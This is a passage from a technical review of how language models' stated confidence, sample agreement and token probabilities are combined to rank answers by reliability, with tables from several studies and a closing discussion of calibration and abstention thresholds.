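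The method of measuring agreement also made a large difference. Replacing BSDetector's similarity score with a count of shared words raised AUROC from 0.769 to 0.857 on CSQA but lowered it from 0.817 to 0.650 on TriviaQA.

Xiong and colleagues tried a different combination, in which each sample votes for its answer with a weight equal to its stated confidence. If sample i gives answer aᵢ with confidence cᵢ, the score for answer a is

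C(a) = (sum of cᵢ over the samples with aᵢ = a) / (sum of cᵢ over all samples).

Suppose three of five samples give the answer 12 with 90% stated confidence and two give 15 with 60%. Agreement for 12 is 0.60, and weighting each answer by its stated confidence raises the score to 2.7/3.9 = 0.69. If every sample has the same stated confidence, the weighted score equals agreement. If every sample gives the same answer, the weighted score is 1 whether the stated confidence is 95% or 30%, so weighting by confidence cannot help pick out the errors among unanimous answers.

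Xiong and colleagues concluded that including stated confidence works better than counting agreement alone. Their results for GPT-4, with five samples per question and a prompt that asked for several guesses, are more mixed. Weighting agreement by stated confidence gave a higher AUROC on five of six question sets. The gain was between 0.018 and 0.051 on four of them, and on business ethics AUROC rose from 0.563 to 0.844. But on GSM8K it fell from 0.844 to 0.410, which is worse than chance and means that wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. Both methods averaged 0.669 over the six sets.

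For GPT-3.5 with step-by-step samples, the weighted score had an average AUROC of 0.745 over five question sets, compared with 0.730 for agreement. Most of the gain came from StrategyQA, a set of common-sense questions, where AUROC rose from 0.608 to 0.662. On GSM8K and professional law, the weighted score was very slightly worse. Stated confidence from a single sample averaged only 0.564 over the five sets. By the calculation above, an equal-weight average of two signals with AUROCs of 0.730 and 0.564 would reach only about 0.71 even if they were uncorrelated, which is lower than agreement alone. When stated confidence is this weak, using it to weight the votes is safer than averaging, since the votes still determine most of the score.

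Rivera, Godbout and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Confidence Elicitation and Sample-based Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Misinformation Mitigation*, adapted BSDetector to a task in which GPT-4 judges whether short political statements are true. They tried six ways of measuring consistency among ten samples and chose how to weight each against stated confidence by cross-validation (fitting the weight on part of the data and testing it on the rest). Adding stated confidence lowered the calibration error (ECE) for all six measures. The best measure's error fell from 0.139 to 0.076, with only a tenth of the weight on stated confidence.

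But the Brier score got worse for three of the six, including that one. All six combined scores had Brier scores of at least 0.316, which is worse than the 0.25 from giving every statement a score of 0.5. Rivera and colleagues did not report an AUROC for the combined scores, so their results show better calibration by one measure but don't establish better discrimination.

### Two samples from a reasoning model

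These studies used models that answered directly or after a short explanation. A reasoning model may consider and reject several candidate answers within one chain of thought. A single sample could then already reflect the uncertainty that repeated sampling would reveal, so measuring agreement between samples would add little information. Extra samples also take a lot of compute.

In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026), Del, Kängsepp and colleagues at the University of Tartu tested the combination on three open-weight reasoning models: gpt-oss-20b at its high-effort setting, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B. They used 17 tasks: three in mathematics, eight in other STEM subjects and six in what they label humanities, which includes law, business and psychology. Most came from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The others were GSM8K,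 GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions) and 60 problems from the AIME mathematics competition. Every answer was an option letter or a number, so agreement was easy to count.

The prompt asked the model to solve the problem and then state a confidence from 1 to 100. It told the model to treat its answer as fixed and to concentrate on its own certainty or doubt instead of solving the problem again. For K samples, Del and colleagues took the most common answer, breaking ties at random, and computed three scores:

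- agreement A, the share of the K samples that gave this answer;
- stated confidence V, the average confidence of the samples that gave it;
- the combined score λA + (1 − λ)V, with λ = 0.5 unless they were testing other weights.

When K is greater than one, V is not a purely stated signal, because the vote determines which confidence values enter the average.

For example, suppose a model answers one question twice, choosing option B both times with confidences of 90 and 80. Then agreement (A) is 1, V is 0.85 and the combined score is 0.925. On another question, it chooses option A with a confidence of 95 and option C with a confidence of 90, and the random tie-break selects option A. Agreement is 0.5, V is 0.95 and the combined score is 0.725. The combined score therefore ranks the first answer higher, even though the second has the higher stated confidence.

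To reduce the influence of lucky or unlucky samples, the researchers generated ten full solutions to each question, with a limit of 60,000 tokens each. To estimate AUROC at a budget of K samples, they drew K of the ten solutions at random for every question, computed AUROC over all the questions, and averaged the results over many draws. This bootstrap measures how much the results vary with the choice of samples, but not with the choice of questions, which stay the same in every draw. The error ranges at eight samples are also somewhat too narrow, since any two draws of eight from the same ten solutions share at least six.

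The table shows AUROC averaged over the models and tasks in each domain.

| Score and number of samples | Mathematics | STEM | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, 2 | 0.734 | 0.758 | 0.704 |
| Agreement, 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| **Combined, 2** | **0.842** | **0.802** | **0.749** |
| Stated confidence, 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
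| Agreement, 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined, 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Del and colleagues emphasise the gain over stated confidence from a single sample, which is 0.129 in mathematics and 0.064 in both STEM and humanities. The combined score uses two samples, so it has twice the computation in that comparison. When stated confidence also uses both samples, the gains are 0.108 in mathematics, 0.044 in STEM and 0.045 in humanities.

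In all three domains, the combined score with two samples had a higher average AUROC than either signal alone with eight. It was ahead on 14 of the 17 individual tasks and trailed the better eight-sample signal by 0.014 or less on the other three (AIME, GPQA Diamond and law). Generating eight solutions did raise the average accuracy of the majority answers by about two percentage points in each domain. A developer who wants better answers may therefore have reason to generate eight samples, but one who only wants to rank answers by reliability would do better to generate two and combine the signals.

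Averaged over the three models, the combined score beat each signal alone on every task when all used the same number of samples. But on GPQA Diamond with eight samples, it was slightly below stated confidence for gpt-oss-20b (0.813 against 0.820) and DeepSeek-R1-8B (0.833 against 0.836).

These results look much more favourable than those for older models, and a plausible reason is that the two signals are closer in strength. When Xiong and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, stated confidence had only about a quarter of agreement's separation. In the Tartu study, with two samples, the weaker signal had between 61% and 87% of the stronger one's separation in all three domains (again an original calculation, from the AUROCs in the table). An equal-weight average is much less likely to do harm when the signals are this close.

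### Is stated confidence always the stronger signal?

Stated confidence was the stronger signal in each domain at every number of samples, and Del and colleagues conclude that agreement "does not overtake" it with up to eight samples. This is true of the domain averages but not of every task. Agreement was ahead on both AIME and law at all three budgets:

| Task | Score | 2 samples | 5 samples | 8 samples |
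|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | Stated confidence | 0.672 | 0.788 | 0.817 |
| AIME | Agreement | 0.826 | 0.859 | 0.900 |
| Law | Stated confidence | 0.585 | 0.596 | 0.594 |
| Law | Agreement | 0.614 | 0.655 | 0.668 |

At eight samples agreement was also narrowly ahead in physics (0.794 against 0.786) and engineering (0.835 against 0.830).

The researchers attribute the AIME result to unusually poor stated confidence on that task. AIME also has only 60 problems. With two samples, gpt-oss-20b solved about 96% of them, so its AUROC depended on two or three wrong answers. The law result is harder to dismiss because the test has 1,101 questions, agreement did best for all three models, and extra samples barely improved stated confidence. The models answered only about half of the law questions correctly, so users would particularly need warnings about wrong answers in this subject.

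The prompt was another reason stated confidence performed weakly in mathematics. In a separate comparison of six ways to obtain a confidence figure, a plain request for confidence in the answer had an AUROC of 0.732 in mathematics, while the prompt from the main experiments, which directs the model towards its own feelings of doubt, had 0.694. The plain request was ahead by only 0.01 in STEM and behind by about the same amount in humanities. A better prompt would have narrowed the gap between stated confidence and the combined score in mathematics, but probably not closed it.

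Three of the six methods had the model read the full chain of thought in a second pass and rate the answer. The best of these reached 0.738 in mathematics, well below the 0.842 that the combined score reached with two samples, although both approaches run the model twice.

Long reasoning also seems to change how strong a signal agreement is. Del and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b at low and high reasoning effort and compared the signals at the same total number of tokens. In mathematics, physics and psychology, agreement was a markedly weaker signal at high effort, while stated confidence remained strong. A ranking of the signals based on older or faster models may therefore not hold for a reasoning model.

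### Weights

The choice of weight made little difference in the Tartu experiments. When the researchers varied the weight λ from 0 (stated confidence only) to 1 (agreement only), average AUROC stayed nearly flat and dropped only near the ends. This held in all three domains and at two, five and eight samples. The researchers conclude that equal weights are good enough in practice.

With two samples, the arithmetic of the score explains much of this. Agreement is either 1 or 0.5, so a disagreement lowers the combined score by 0.5λ. Stated confidence would have to be 0.5λ/(1 − λ) higher to offset that. At equal weights this is 50 percentage points, which will be a rare difference if most stated values are high. The score therefore works almost like a two-step sort that puts questions with matching answers first and then orders each group by stated confidence. Once λ reaches two-thirds, no difference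 in stated confidence can outweigh a disagreement, and every larger weight below 1 produces the same ranking. At λ = 1, stated confidence no longer counts, so all the questions with matching answers are tied.

The weight λ has more influence with eight samples. One dissenting sample lowers agreement by 0.125, so at equal weights a difference of 12.5 points in stated confidence can offset it. The flat curve at eight samples is therefore better evidence that the result doesn't depend on a lucky choice of λ. But the curves show averages over models and tasks, so stated confidence could still deserve less weight in some subjects, such as law.

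Equal weights also may not give the two signals equal influence. Del and colleagues average the scores without first rescaling them to the same spread. If nearly all stated values lie between 80% and 100%, as they did in the older models that Xiong and colleagues tested, stated confidence can change the average by at most 0.1, while agreement can change it by several times as much. This limits the harm somewhat when stated confidence is poor, but a weight that works for one model may not suit another whose stated values vary more.

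### More samples

More samples improve the combined score, but with diminishing returns. Going from two samples to eight raised its AUROC by 0.042 in mathematics, 0.018 in STEM and 0.021 in humanities, but took four times the computation.

Del and colleagues explain this by the correlation between the two signals, measured with Kendall's τ, which compares how often two scores put a pair of questions in the same order with how often they put them in opposite orders. In every domain the correlation started low and rose with the number of samples, and it was lower in mathematics than elsewhere. They infer that the signals contain different information when samples are few and converge as more are added, so combining them helps most when samples are few.

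Noise must account for part of the low correlation at two samples. If a model gives one answer to a question 80% of the time and another answer the remaining 20%, two samples will match 68% of the time, so whether agreement is 1 or 0.5 is largely luck. With eight samples, luck matters less and agreement better measures how consistent the model is. If consistency and stated confidence both reflect the difficulty of the question, the correlation between agreement and stated confidence will rise as the noise falls, even if neither signal has lost the information that only it carries.

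The AUROC figures fit this reading fairly well. If combining helped less as the signals converged, the combined score's lead over stated confidence at the same number of samples should shrink as samples were added. It shrinks from 0.108 at two samples to 0.070 at eight in mathematics, but only from 0.044 to 0.037 in STEM, and it hardly changes in humanities (0.045 and 0.044). As samples accumulate, agreement becomes more correlated with stated confidence but also much better at identifying right answers, and these two changes roughly cancel out.

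For STEM at eight samples, the AUROCs of the two signals and their combination imply a correlation of roughly 0.3 under the model from the start of the section, assuming the weights were close to the best ones. At two samples, the combined score of 0.802 is slightly higher than the 0.794 that the model predicts for uncorrelated signals, probably because a bell curve is a poor fit for a signal with only two values. Some of the gain may also come from breaking the many ties in agreement.

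### Does the gain depend on the subject?

Del and colleagues report that the signals combine best in mathematics, and they link this to developers training reasoning models heavily on mathematical problems with checkable answers. But the larger average gain in mathematics comes mostly from one dataset, AIME. The gain over stated confidence averaged 0.108 in mathematics and about 0.045 elsewhere, and AIME, which makes up a third of the mathematics average, had a gain of 0.223. The gains on the two large mathematics sets were 0.044 (MMLU-Pro) and 0.058 (GSM8K), which is within the range for individual subjects outside mathematics, from 0.031 in business to 0.069 in law.

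The large gain on AIME also comes from comparing the combined score with the weaker of its two parts. Agreement alone had an AUROC of 0.826 on those problems, and adding stated confidence raised it to 0.895. Measured against the better signal on each task, the average gain at two samples is 0.057 in mathematics, 0.044 in STEM and 0.040 in humanities. Mathematics still gains the most, but its lead is much smaller than in the domain averages.

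The benefit of additional samples differs more clearly between subjects. On the two large mathematics sets, which exclude AIME, going from two samples to eight raised the combined score by an average of 0.040, about twice the increase in the other domains. Stated confidence also improved more with sampling on those sets than elsewhere. Training on mathematics could be the cause, but the experiment compares subjects rather than training methods, and the subjects also differ in difficulty and answer format. For instance, GSM8K requires a number, so two wrong answers are less likely to match by chance than on a multiple-choice question.

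## How much of the gain comes from the combination itself?

At equal numbers of samples, the combined score in the Tartu study had an average AUROC 0.04 to 0.11 higher than stated confidence alone. Such a gain could have causes other than joining a stated signal to an implicit one. A combined score usually takes more distinct values than its parts, so it breaks ties, and it often uses more computation than the score it replaces. A second implicit signal might also have helped just as much as a stated one.

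### Eight values for 872 sentences

Stated confidence is a coarse measure. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had the open-weight model Qwen3-32B label 872 sentences from film reviews (the SST-2 test set) as positive or negative and state a confidence from 0 to 100. The model used only eight confidence values and gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. The researchers found similar clustering on three other classification tasks and in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Using a scale from 0 to 9 instead made little difference.

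With so few values, a user has few thresholds to choose from. On SST-2, one threshold rejected 23.6% of the answers and left the rest 97.9% accurate. The next one up rejected 39.7% and left the rest 98.7% accurate.

Coarse scores also make methods harder to compare. A common measure is the area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC), where higher is better. The curve shows the accuracy of the remaining answers as the system rejects more answers, starting with those that have the lowest scores. By convention, it ends at 100% accuracy when the system has rejected everything. A coarse score gives only a few points on this curve, so the area depends on how researchers connect them.

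Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right, and the score is agreement between two samples. Seven answers have matching samples, and five of those are right. Three have samples that differ, and one of those is right. A user can accept all ten answers at 60% accuracy, or reject the three and get 5/7, or 71%. If the curve moves in steps, accuracy stays at 60% until the user has rejected 30% of the answers and then stays at 71%:

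0.3 × 0.60 + 0.7 × 0.714 = 0.68.

If straight lines join the points, accuracy climbs from 60% to 71% and then from 71% to 100%:

0.3 × 0.657 + 0.7 × 0.857 = 0.80.

The second figure includes accuracies that no threshold on this score can produce. Merdjanovska and colleagues calculated AUARC both ways for five methods. The table shows Qwen3-32B's averages over the four tasks, with ranks in brackets.

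| Method | Straight lines | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement, 4 samples | 0.808 (1) | 0.683 (5) |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 (2) | 0.713 (4) |
| Stated confidence, two guesses | 0.757 (3) | 0.731 (2) |
| Stated confidence, average of 4 samples | 0.741 (4) | 0.734 (1) |
| Token probability of the label | 0.723 (5) | 0.723 (3) |

Agreement drops from first place to last, with an area not far above the 0.652 that random scores achieve. The area for token probability, which hardly ever produces ties, stays the same. The researchers recommend connecting the points on the curve with steps, and they found that the published code of several earlier studies used straight lines.

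Steps are slightly too strict, because a user can reject tied answers at random. In the ten-question example, a user can reject one of the three answers with differing samples at random, and the remaining nine will be 63% accurate on average. Counting these options raises the stepwise area from 0.68 to 0.69. But rejecting answers at random from the seven with matching samples leaves expected accuracy at 71%, so the straight line's long climb to 100% is unjustified. That climb accounts for most of the inflation in the example, and probably for most of agreement's 12.5-point drop in the study.

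### Do broken ties explain the gain in AUROC?

AUROC treats ties differently. The ten answers form 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher agreement in ten pairs and the lower agreement in two, and the other twelve are tied. The usual calculation counts a tie as half, so AUROC is (10 + 6)/24 = 0.67. If we break the ties at random instead, we expect the right answer to rank higher in six of the twelve tied pairs, so the expected AUROC is still 0.67. A single draw could give anything from 0.42 to 0.92, but more distinct values alone don't raise AUROC on average.

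Now suppose stated confidence breaks the ties and puts nine of the twelve pairs in the correct order. AUROC rises to 19/24, or 0.79, because stated confidence carries information about which answers are right. In the Tartu study, adding stated confidence to agreement between two samples also raised AUROC. If Del and colleagues counted ties in the usual way, finer resolution alone can't explain that rise. But another finely graded signal, such as token probability, might have broken the ties equally well.

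### Weighting each digit by its probability

Merdjanovska and colleagues propose their own remedy for ties, which combines stated confidence with token probabilities. When a model writes "95%", it chooses the 9 and the 5 from probability distributions over possible digits. Their method replaces each digit with its average under that distribution:

score = 10 × Σ d · P(tens digit = d) + Σ d · P(units digit = d).

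Suppose the model writes "95%" on two questions. On the first, it gives the tens digit a 70% chance of being 9 and a 30% chance of being 8. The average is 8.7, which contributes 87 points. It gives the units digit an 80% chance of being 5 and a 20% chance of being 0, which contributes 4 points, for a score of 91. On the second question, it gives the tens digit a 95% chance of being 9 and a 5% chance of being 8. With the same probabilities for the units digit, the score is 93.5, so the two answers no longer tie.

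The formula is approximate because it uses the model's probabilities for the units digit after a 9, and these might have been different after an 8. Calculating the exact average would require running the model again for each possible tens digit. The method also needs a model that writes each digit as a separate token.

On the four tasks, Qwen3-32B's stated confidence took between 8 and 12 distinct values, and the weighted version between 630 and 2,227. The next table compares the methods, with AUARC calculated from a stepped curve and token counts given relative to asking for the label alone.

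| Method | AUROC | AUARC | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.661 | 0.713 | 1.7× |
| Token probability of the label | 0.623 | 0.723 | 1.0× |
| **Stated confidence, weighted digits** | 0.670 | 0.736 | 1.7× |
| Stated confidence, two guesses | 0.689 | 0.731 | 2.3× |
| Stated confidence, average of 4 samples | 0.678 | 0.734 | 6.8× |

Weighting the digits raised AUARC by 0.023 over plain stated confidence with no extra computation, but raised AUROC by only 0.009. Random tie-breaking can raise a stepwise AUARC but not the expected AUROC, so much of the improvement may come from finer scores with fewer ties rather than from new information. The study doesn't include a comparison with plain stated confidence with its ties broken at random, which would settle this.

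The researchers' practical example has the same problem. Reaching 98% accuracy on SST-2 required rejecting 39.7% of the answers with plain stated confidence, but only 28.1% with weighted digits. However, a looser threshold on plain stated confidence already gave 97.9%, with about 14 errors among roughly 665 remaining answers, so one fewer error would have met the target. By this report's own calculation from the rounded figures, also rejecting random answers from the next confidence group up would reach 98% on average, with about 26% of answers rejected in total.

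Asking for two guesses, which uses only the model's text, also gave a higher AUROC than weighting the digits and a lower calibration error (0.202 against 0.234). A better question can therefore match or beat this combination. Merdjanovska and colleagues report the weighted version only for Qwen3-32B answering without a chain of thought, because the service they used to run Claude doesn't return token probabilities.

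### Combining two implicit signals

A score can also combine two signals without asking the model anything. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, multiply the uncertainty in the token probabilities by the disagreement among samples. For an answer y and M sampled answers,

U(y) = −ln p(y) × (1/M) Σ (1 − similarity of y to sample i).

A separate language model rates each similarity from 0 to 1. If an answer has probability 0.6, the first factor is 0.51. Multiplying this by an average dissimilarity of 0.2 gives an uncertainty of 0.10, while an average dissimilarity of 0.6 gives 0.31. If every sample means the same as the answer, the product is zero no matter how improbable the wording is. The formula therefore can't rank unanimous answers, except through small differences in the similarity ratings. A vote weighted by stated confidence can't rank unanimous answers either.

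Vashurin and colleagues tested three versions of the first factor: the probability of the whole answer, a version adjusted for length, and the average entropy of the token distributions. They used three open-weight models on question answering, translation and summarisation, and scored each version by its prediction-rejection ratio, which is 0 for rejecting outputs at random and 1 for rejecting the worst first. Multiplying by disagreement improved the average ratio in 26 of 27 combinations of version, model and task. In question answering, the ratio for the length-adjusted version rose from 0.532 to 0.571 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.587 to 0.613 for Mistral 7B and from 0.627 to 0.647 for Falcon 3 7B.

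So combining signals can help even when neither is stated confidence. These models lacked the assistant training that tends to worsen the calibration of token probabilities, so the results may overstate how well token probability works in assistant models. Still, crediting a gain to stated confidence requires showing that it adds something a pair of implicit measures lacks.

### Do extra samples pay for themselves?

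*Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) compared CoCoA with its two parts and with stated confidence on Llama 3.2 3B, a small assistant model. It also tested Xiong and colleagues' weighted vote, with five samples. The table shows AUROC. BoolQ consists of yes/no questions, and SQuAD tests reading comprehension.

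| Score (samples) | BoolQ | SQuAD | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence (1) | 0.646 | 0.573 | 0.700 | 0.548 |
| Vote weighted by stated confidence (5) | 0.636 | 0.746 | 0.690 | 0.736 |
| Agreement (5) | – | 0.758 | 0.793 | – |
| Token probability (1) | 0.673 | 0.836 | 0.841 | 0.838 |
| CoCoA (10) | 0.687 | 0.844 | 0.841 | 0.786 |

Hobelsberger and colleagues conclude that CoCoA is the most reliable method overall. But CoCoA, which uses ten samples, beat the token probability of a single answer by only 0.014 AUROC on BoolQ and 0.008 on SQuAD. It tied on TriviaQA and was 0.052 worse on GSM8K. With at most 500 questions per dataset, the two small leads could easily be due to chance. Extra computation and a second signal therefore don't guarantee better discrimination, and they can make it worse.

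CoCoA had the lowest calibration error on SQuAD and GSM8K. But its raw values aren't probabilities, so the researchers rescaled them to between 0 and 1 using the smallest value in the test data and one close to the largest. Its calibration error therefore partly reflects the rescaling.

The weighted vote is the only score in the table that combines stated confidence with an implicit signal. It scored below agreement alone on both sets where Hobelsberger and colleagues report both. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of stated confidence, because the vote counts matching answers while the agreement score averages similarities in meaning.

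The methods also scored different answers. On TriviaQA, the answers scored by stated confidence were about 50% accurate, while those scored by token probability were 61% accurate, so some of the difference in AUROC may come from the answers rather than the signals. Hobelsberger and colleagues point out that stated confidence could replace token probability in CoCoA's formula. Testing this would have directly compared how well each works in combination with agreement, but they chose token probability because it was less overconfident and report no results for the alternative.

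Extra computation can't explain the Tartu result, because the combined score with two samples did better on average than either signal alone with eight samples.

### BSDetector among 21 methods

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 methods, including BSDetector, which combines the model's assessment of its own answer with agreement among sampled answers. The tests used two small Qwen3 models, two small Llama 3.2 models and the much larger DeepSeek-V3, on TriviaQA, GSM8K and a set of 164 programming problems.

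In their overall ranking for direct answers, two agreement methods come first, including Deg, which uses the average similarity between all pairs of samples. The probability of the whole answer comes next, followed by a third tier of BSDetector, P(True) and stated probability. BSDetector, the combined score, therefore ranks below both kinds of implicit signal used alone.

But the ranking averages seven measures, and not all of them suit this question. Two of them, AUARC and the area under the risk-coverage curve, add up to about 100% in every row, so the ranking counts nearly the same result twice. Three others measure calibration, which rescaling could correct.

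AUARC is also hard to compare across methods because it depends heavily on how many answers were right. For Qwen3-4B answering GSM8K directly, stated probability had an AUROC of 0.59 and an AUARC of 0.31, while the probability of the whole answer had an AUROC of 0.61 and an AUARC of 0.06. With such similar AUROCs, the AUARCs can't differ that much on the same answers, so the two methods must have been scored on sets of answers with very different accuracy.

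AUROC gives a more useful picture. The following figures are for answers that the models wrote after reasoning step by step.

| Model | Questions | Stated probability | Deg | BSDetector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | TriviaQA | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-4B | TriviaQA | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | TriviaQA | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GSM8K | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
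| Llama 3.2 1B | GSM8K | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

For all three models, BSDetector did far worse than agreement on trivia but had the highest AUROC of all the tested methods on school mathematics. In Chen and Mueller's mathematics tests, BSDetector compared a direct answer with samples that used step-by-step reasoning. Here the original answer used step-by-step reasoning too, which makes these results more informative. BSDetector's lead over the best purely implicit method on GSM8K was between 0.02 and 0.04, much less than the leads that Chen and Mueller reported over their baselines.

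Poor self-assessment alone probably can't explain the trivia results. BSDetector normally gives 70% of the weight to agreement, so if its agreement score were good, the combined score shouldn't end up near chance. When Llama 3.2 1B answered trivia questions directly, BSDetector's AUROC was 0.45, while Deg's was 0.81. BSDetector's measure of agreement must have worked badly there, perhaps because such a small model handles its prompts poorly. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence on whether adding self-assessment would improve a well-made agreement score.

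### Tuned ensembles

Fixed weights can hide a useful signal or let a poor one worsen the combined score. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, instead take a weighted average of any number of scores and tune the weights on answers the user has graded. The scores can come from agreement, token probabilities, or a language model that judges the answer. The judge can be a different model or the one that wrote the answer, in which case its verdict is a form of stated confidence. Their software package, described in *UQLM* (2025), uses BSDetector's components by default.

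Bouchard and Chauhan report that the tuned average typically beats each of its components. They also report that agreement and token probabilities consistently beat the judges, and that the ranking of the individual scores varies a good deal between sets of questions. That variation is a good reason to tune the weights for each use.

An average of agreement, token probability and a judge's score could beat each of the three alone even if the judge's score were useless, because tuning can give that score almost no weight. To measure the judge's contribution, one would have to remove its score, tune the remaining weights again and compare the two averages on new questions.

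None of the studies of combined scores described so far adds stated confidence to a pair of implicit signals and reports the change in AUROC. Kumaran's regressions on correctness come closest, and they suggest that stated confidence adds very little to implicit signals in non-reasoning models.

### Controls for a convincing experiment

To isolate the contribution of stated confidence, an experiment should fix one set of answers and have every method score those answers. It could then compare agreement plus stated confidence with several alternatives:

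| Alternative | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Agreement plus stated confidence, with the stated values shuffled among questions that have equal agreement | Finer resolution |
| Each signal alone, using the same total number of tokens | More computation |
| Agreement plus token probability | Any second signal would do |
| Agreement plus token probability plus stated confidence | Stated confidence repeats what the implicit signals contain |

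Shuffling the stated values across answers keeps their distribution, and so the number of ties, but destroys any information they hold about individual answers. If the shuffled score did as well as the real one, resolution would explain the whole gain.

Researchers should tune each combination's weights on separate questions, since comparing a tuned score with an untuned one favours the tuned score. They should also resample the questions, not just the answers, to estimate how much the result depends on the test set. They should try more than one way of asking for confidence, because in the Humboldt and Amazon study, asking for two guesses improved AUROC more than weighting the digits did.

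The choice of signal to compare with stated confidence matters most for reasoning models, because token probability is often a weak signal there. When Merdjanovska and colleagues switched on Qwen3-32B's reasoning, the AUROC of token probability fell from 0.623 to 0.529, while the AUROC of stated confidence hardly changed (0.661 and 0.659). In such a model, combining agreement with stated confidence could easily work better than combining it with token probability. A harder test would compare stated confidence with a signal that still varies after long reasoning, such as a probe on the hidden states or the length of the chain of thought.

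## Does a combined signal lead to better abstention?

A system that can abstain has to use its score to decide whether to give each answer. A combined score that ranks answers better can improve these decisions, but only if the system sets the right cut-off, which depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

### When is an answer worth giving?

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, for some t between 0 and 1. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

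p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Multiplying the expected score by 1 − t, which is positive, leaves p − t, so answering beats abstaining exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. At t = 0.75, an answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2.

A score with a higher AUROC doesn't always earn more points. Suppose two scores rank the same ten answers, six right (R) and four wrong (W), from highest to lowest:

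- Score A: R R R W R R R W W W
- Score B: R R R R W W R W R W

A score with a higher AUROC can still lead to worse abstention, because AUROC gives equal weight to mistakes anywhere in the ranking, while results at a strict threshold depend mostly on the top of it. For example, score A has an AUROC of 0.88 and score B has 0.79. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, the best cut-off on score A yields 3 points and the best cut-off on score B yields 4. With a penalty of 1 point, score A yields 5 points and score B yields 4.

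### Calibrating the score first

Most combined scores are not probabilities. If a model gives the same answer in every sample and states 90% confidence, agreement is 1.0 and the equal-weight average is 0.95, but the share of such answers that are right may not be 95%. Suppose a developer checks the score on held-out questions with known answers and finds that 28 of the 40 answers scoring about 0.95 are right. Such an answer then has about a 70% chance of being right, so the system should abstain at t = 0.75. If it compared the raw 0.95 with the threshold, it would answer and lose 0.2 points on average.

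Isotonic regression makes this correction across the whole range of scores. It fits a curve that maps each score to the share of answers that are correct, and the curve never falls as the score rises. The ranking of answers stays the same except for some new ties, but many decisions to answer or abstain can change.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, measured the effect of calibrating P(True) on 12 open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At t = 0.75, a cut-off on raw P(True) lost an average of 0.40 points per question, far worse than never answering. After isotonic regression, the same signal gained 0.05 points. For one of the models, OLMo 3 7B, calibrating on 100 labelled questions still left a small loss, 200 gave a small gain, and using all 2,540 available questions increased that gain only slightly.

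The calibration questions also have to resemble the ones users will ask. When Moon calibrated on TriviaQA and applied the result to PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects, the rule was too bold. It answered 29% of questions at t = 0.75 and lost points overall. Calibrating on PopQA and applying the result to TriviaQA made the rule too cautious. Moon's rule used only one signal, P(True), but a combined score needs the same calibration, plus extra labelled questions if the developer tunes its weights.

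### Three ways to abstain

A developer can ask the model to abstain when it is unsure, use a rule outside the model to withhold answers, or do both. The rule can use the model's stated confidence, an implicit signal, or a score that combines the two. These designs differ in which errors they let through and which correct answers they withhold.

| Design | Wrong answers that reach the user | Right answers that don't |
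|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Those the model is willing to commit to | Those the model declines, whether from doubt or because of the prompt's wording |
| Outside rule | Those with high scores, such as a mistake the model repeats in every sample | Those with low scores, such as a right answer that appears in only some samples |
| Both in sequence | Only those that pass both | Those that fail either one |

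*Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations* (Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) compares abstention based on hedging in the model's dialogue with abstention based on statistical measures of uncertainty.

### Do models follow a scoring rule in the prompt?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that tests state the threshold in the prompt, because tests that count only right answers reward guessing. In their version, a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0 and an abstention scores t, which leads to the same threshold. According to Moon, the four frontier models in their case study abstained more as t rose, but at t = 0.75 and t = 0.9 all four scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

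Moon put this rule in the prompt and asked the 12 open models 500 short factual questions, then repeated the test with one added line telling them to reply with only their answer or "I abstain". The table shows the average share of questions the models declined.

| Prompt | No threshold | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the reply line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the reply line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

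The reply line raised abstention by about 70 percentage points at every threshold. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but it slightly lowered it both with and without the reply line. Abstention with the reply line was already at 93%, which left little room for an increase. Four other open models had more room, declining between 38% and 66% of questions with the reply line, but the higher threshold added at most 3.4 points.

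Other wording changes also had large effects. At a threshold of 75%, stating the rule as point penalties led to 24% abstention, and two paraphrases led to 35% and 10%. A sentence that allowed the model to say "I don't know", without giving a threshold, led to 55%.

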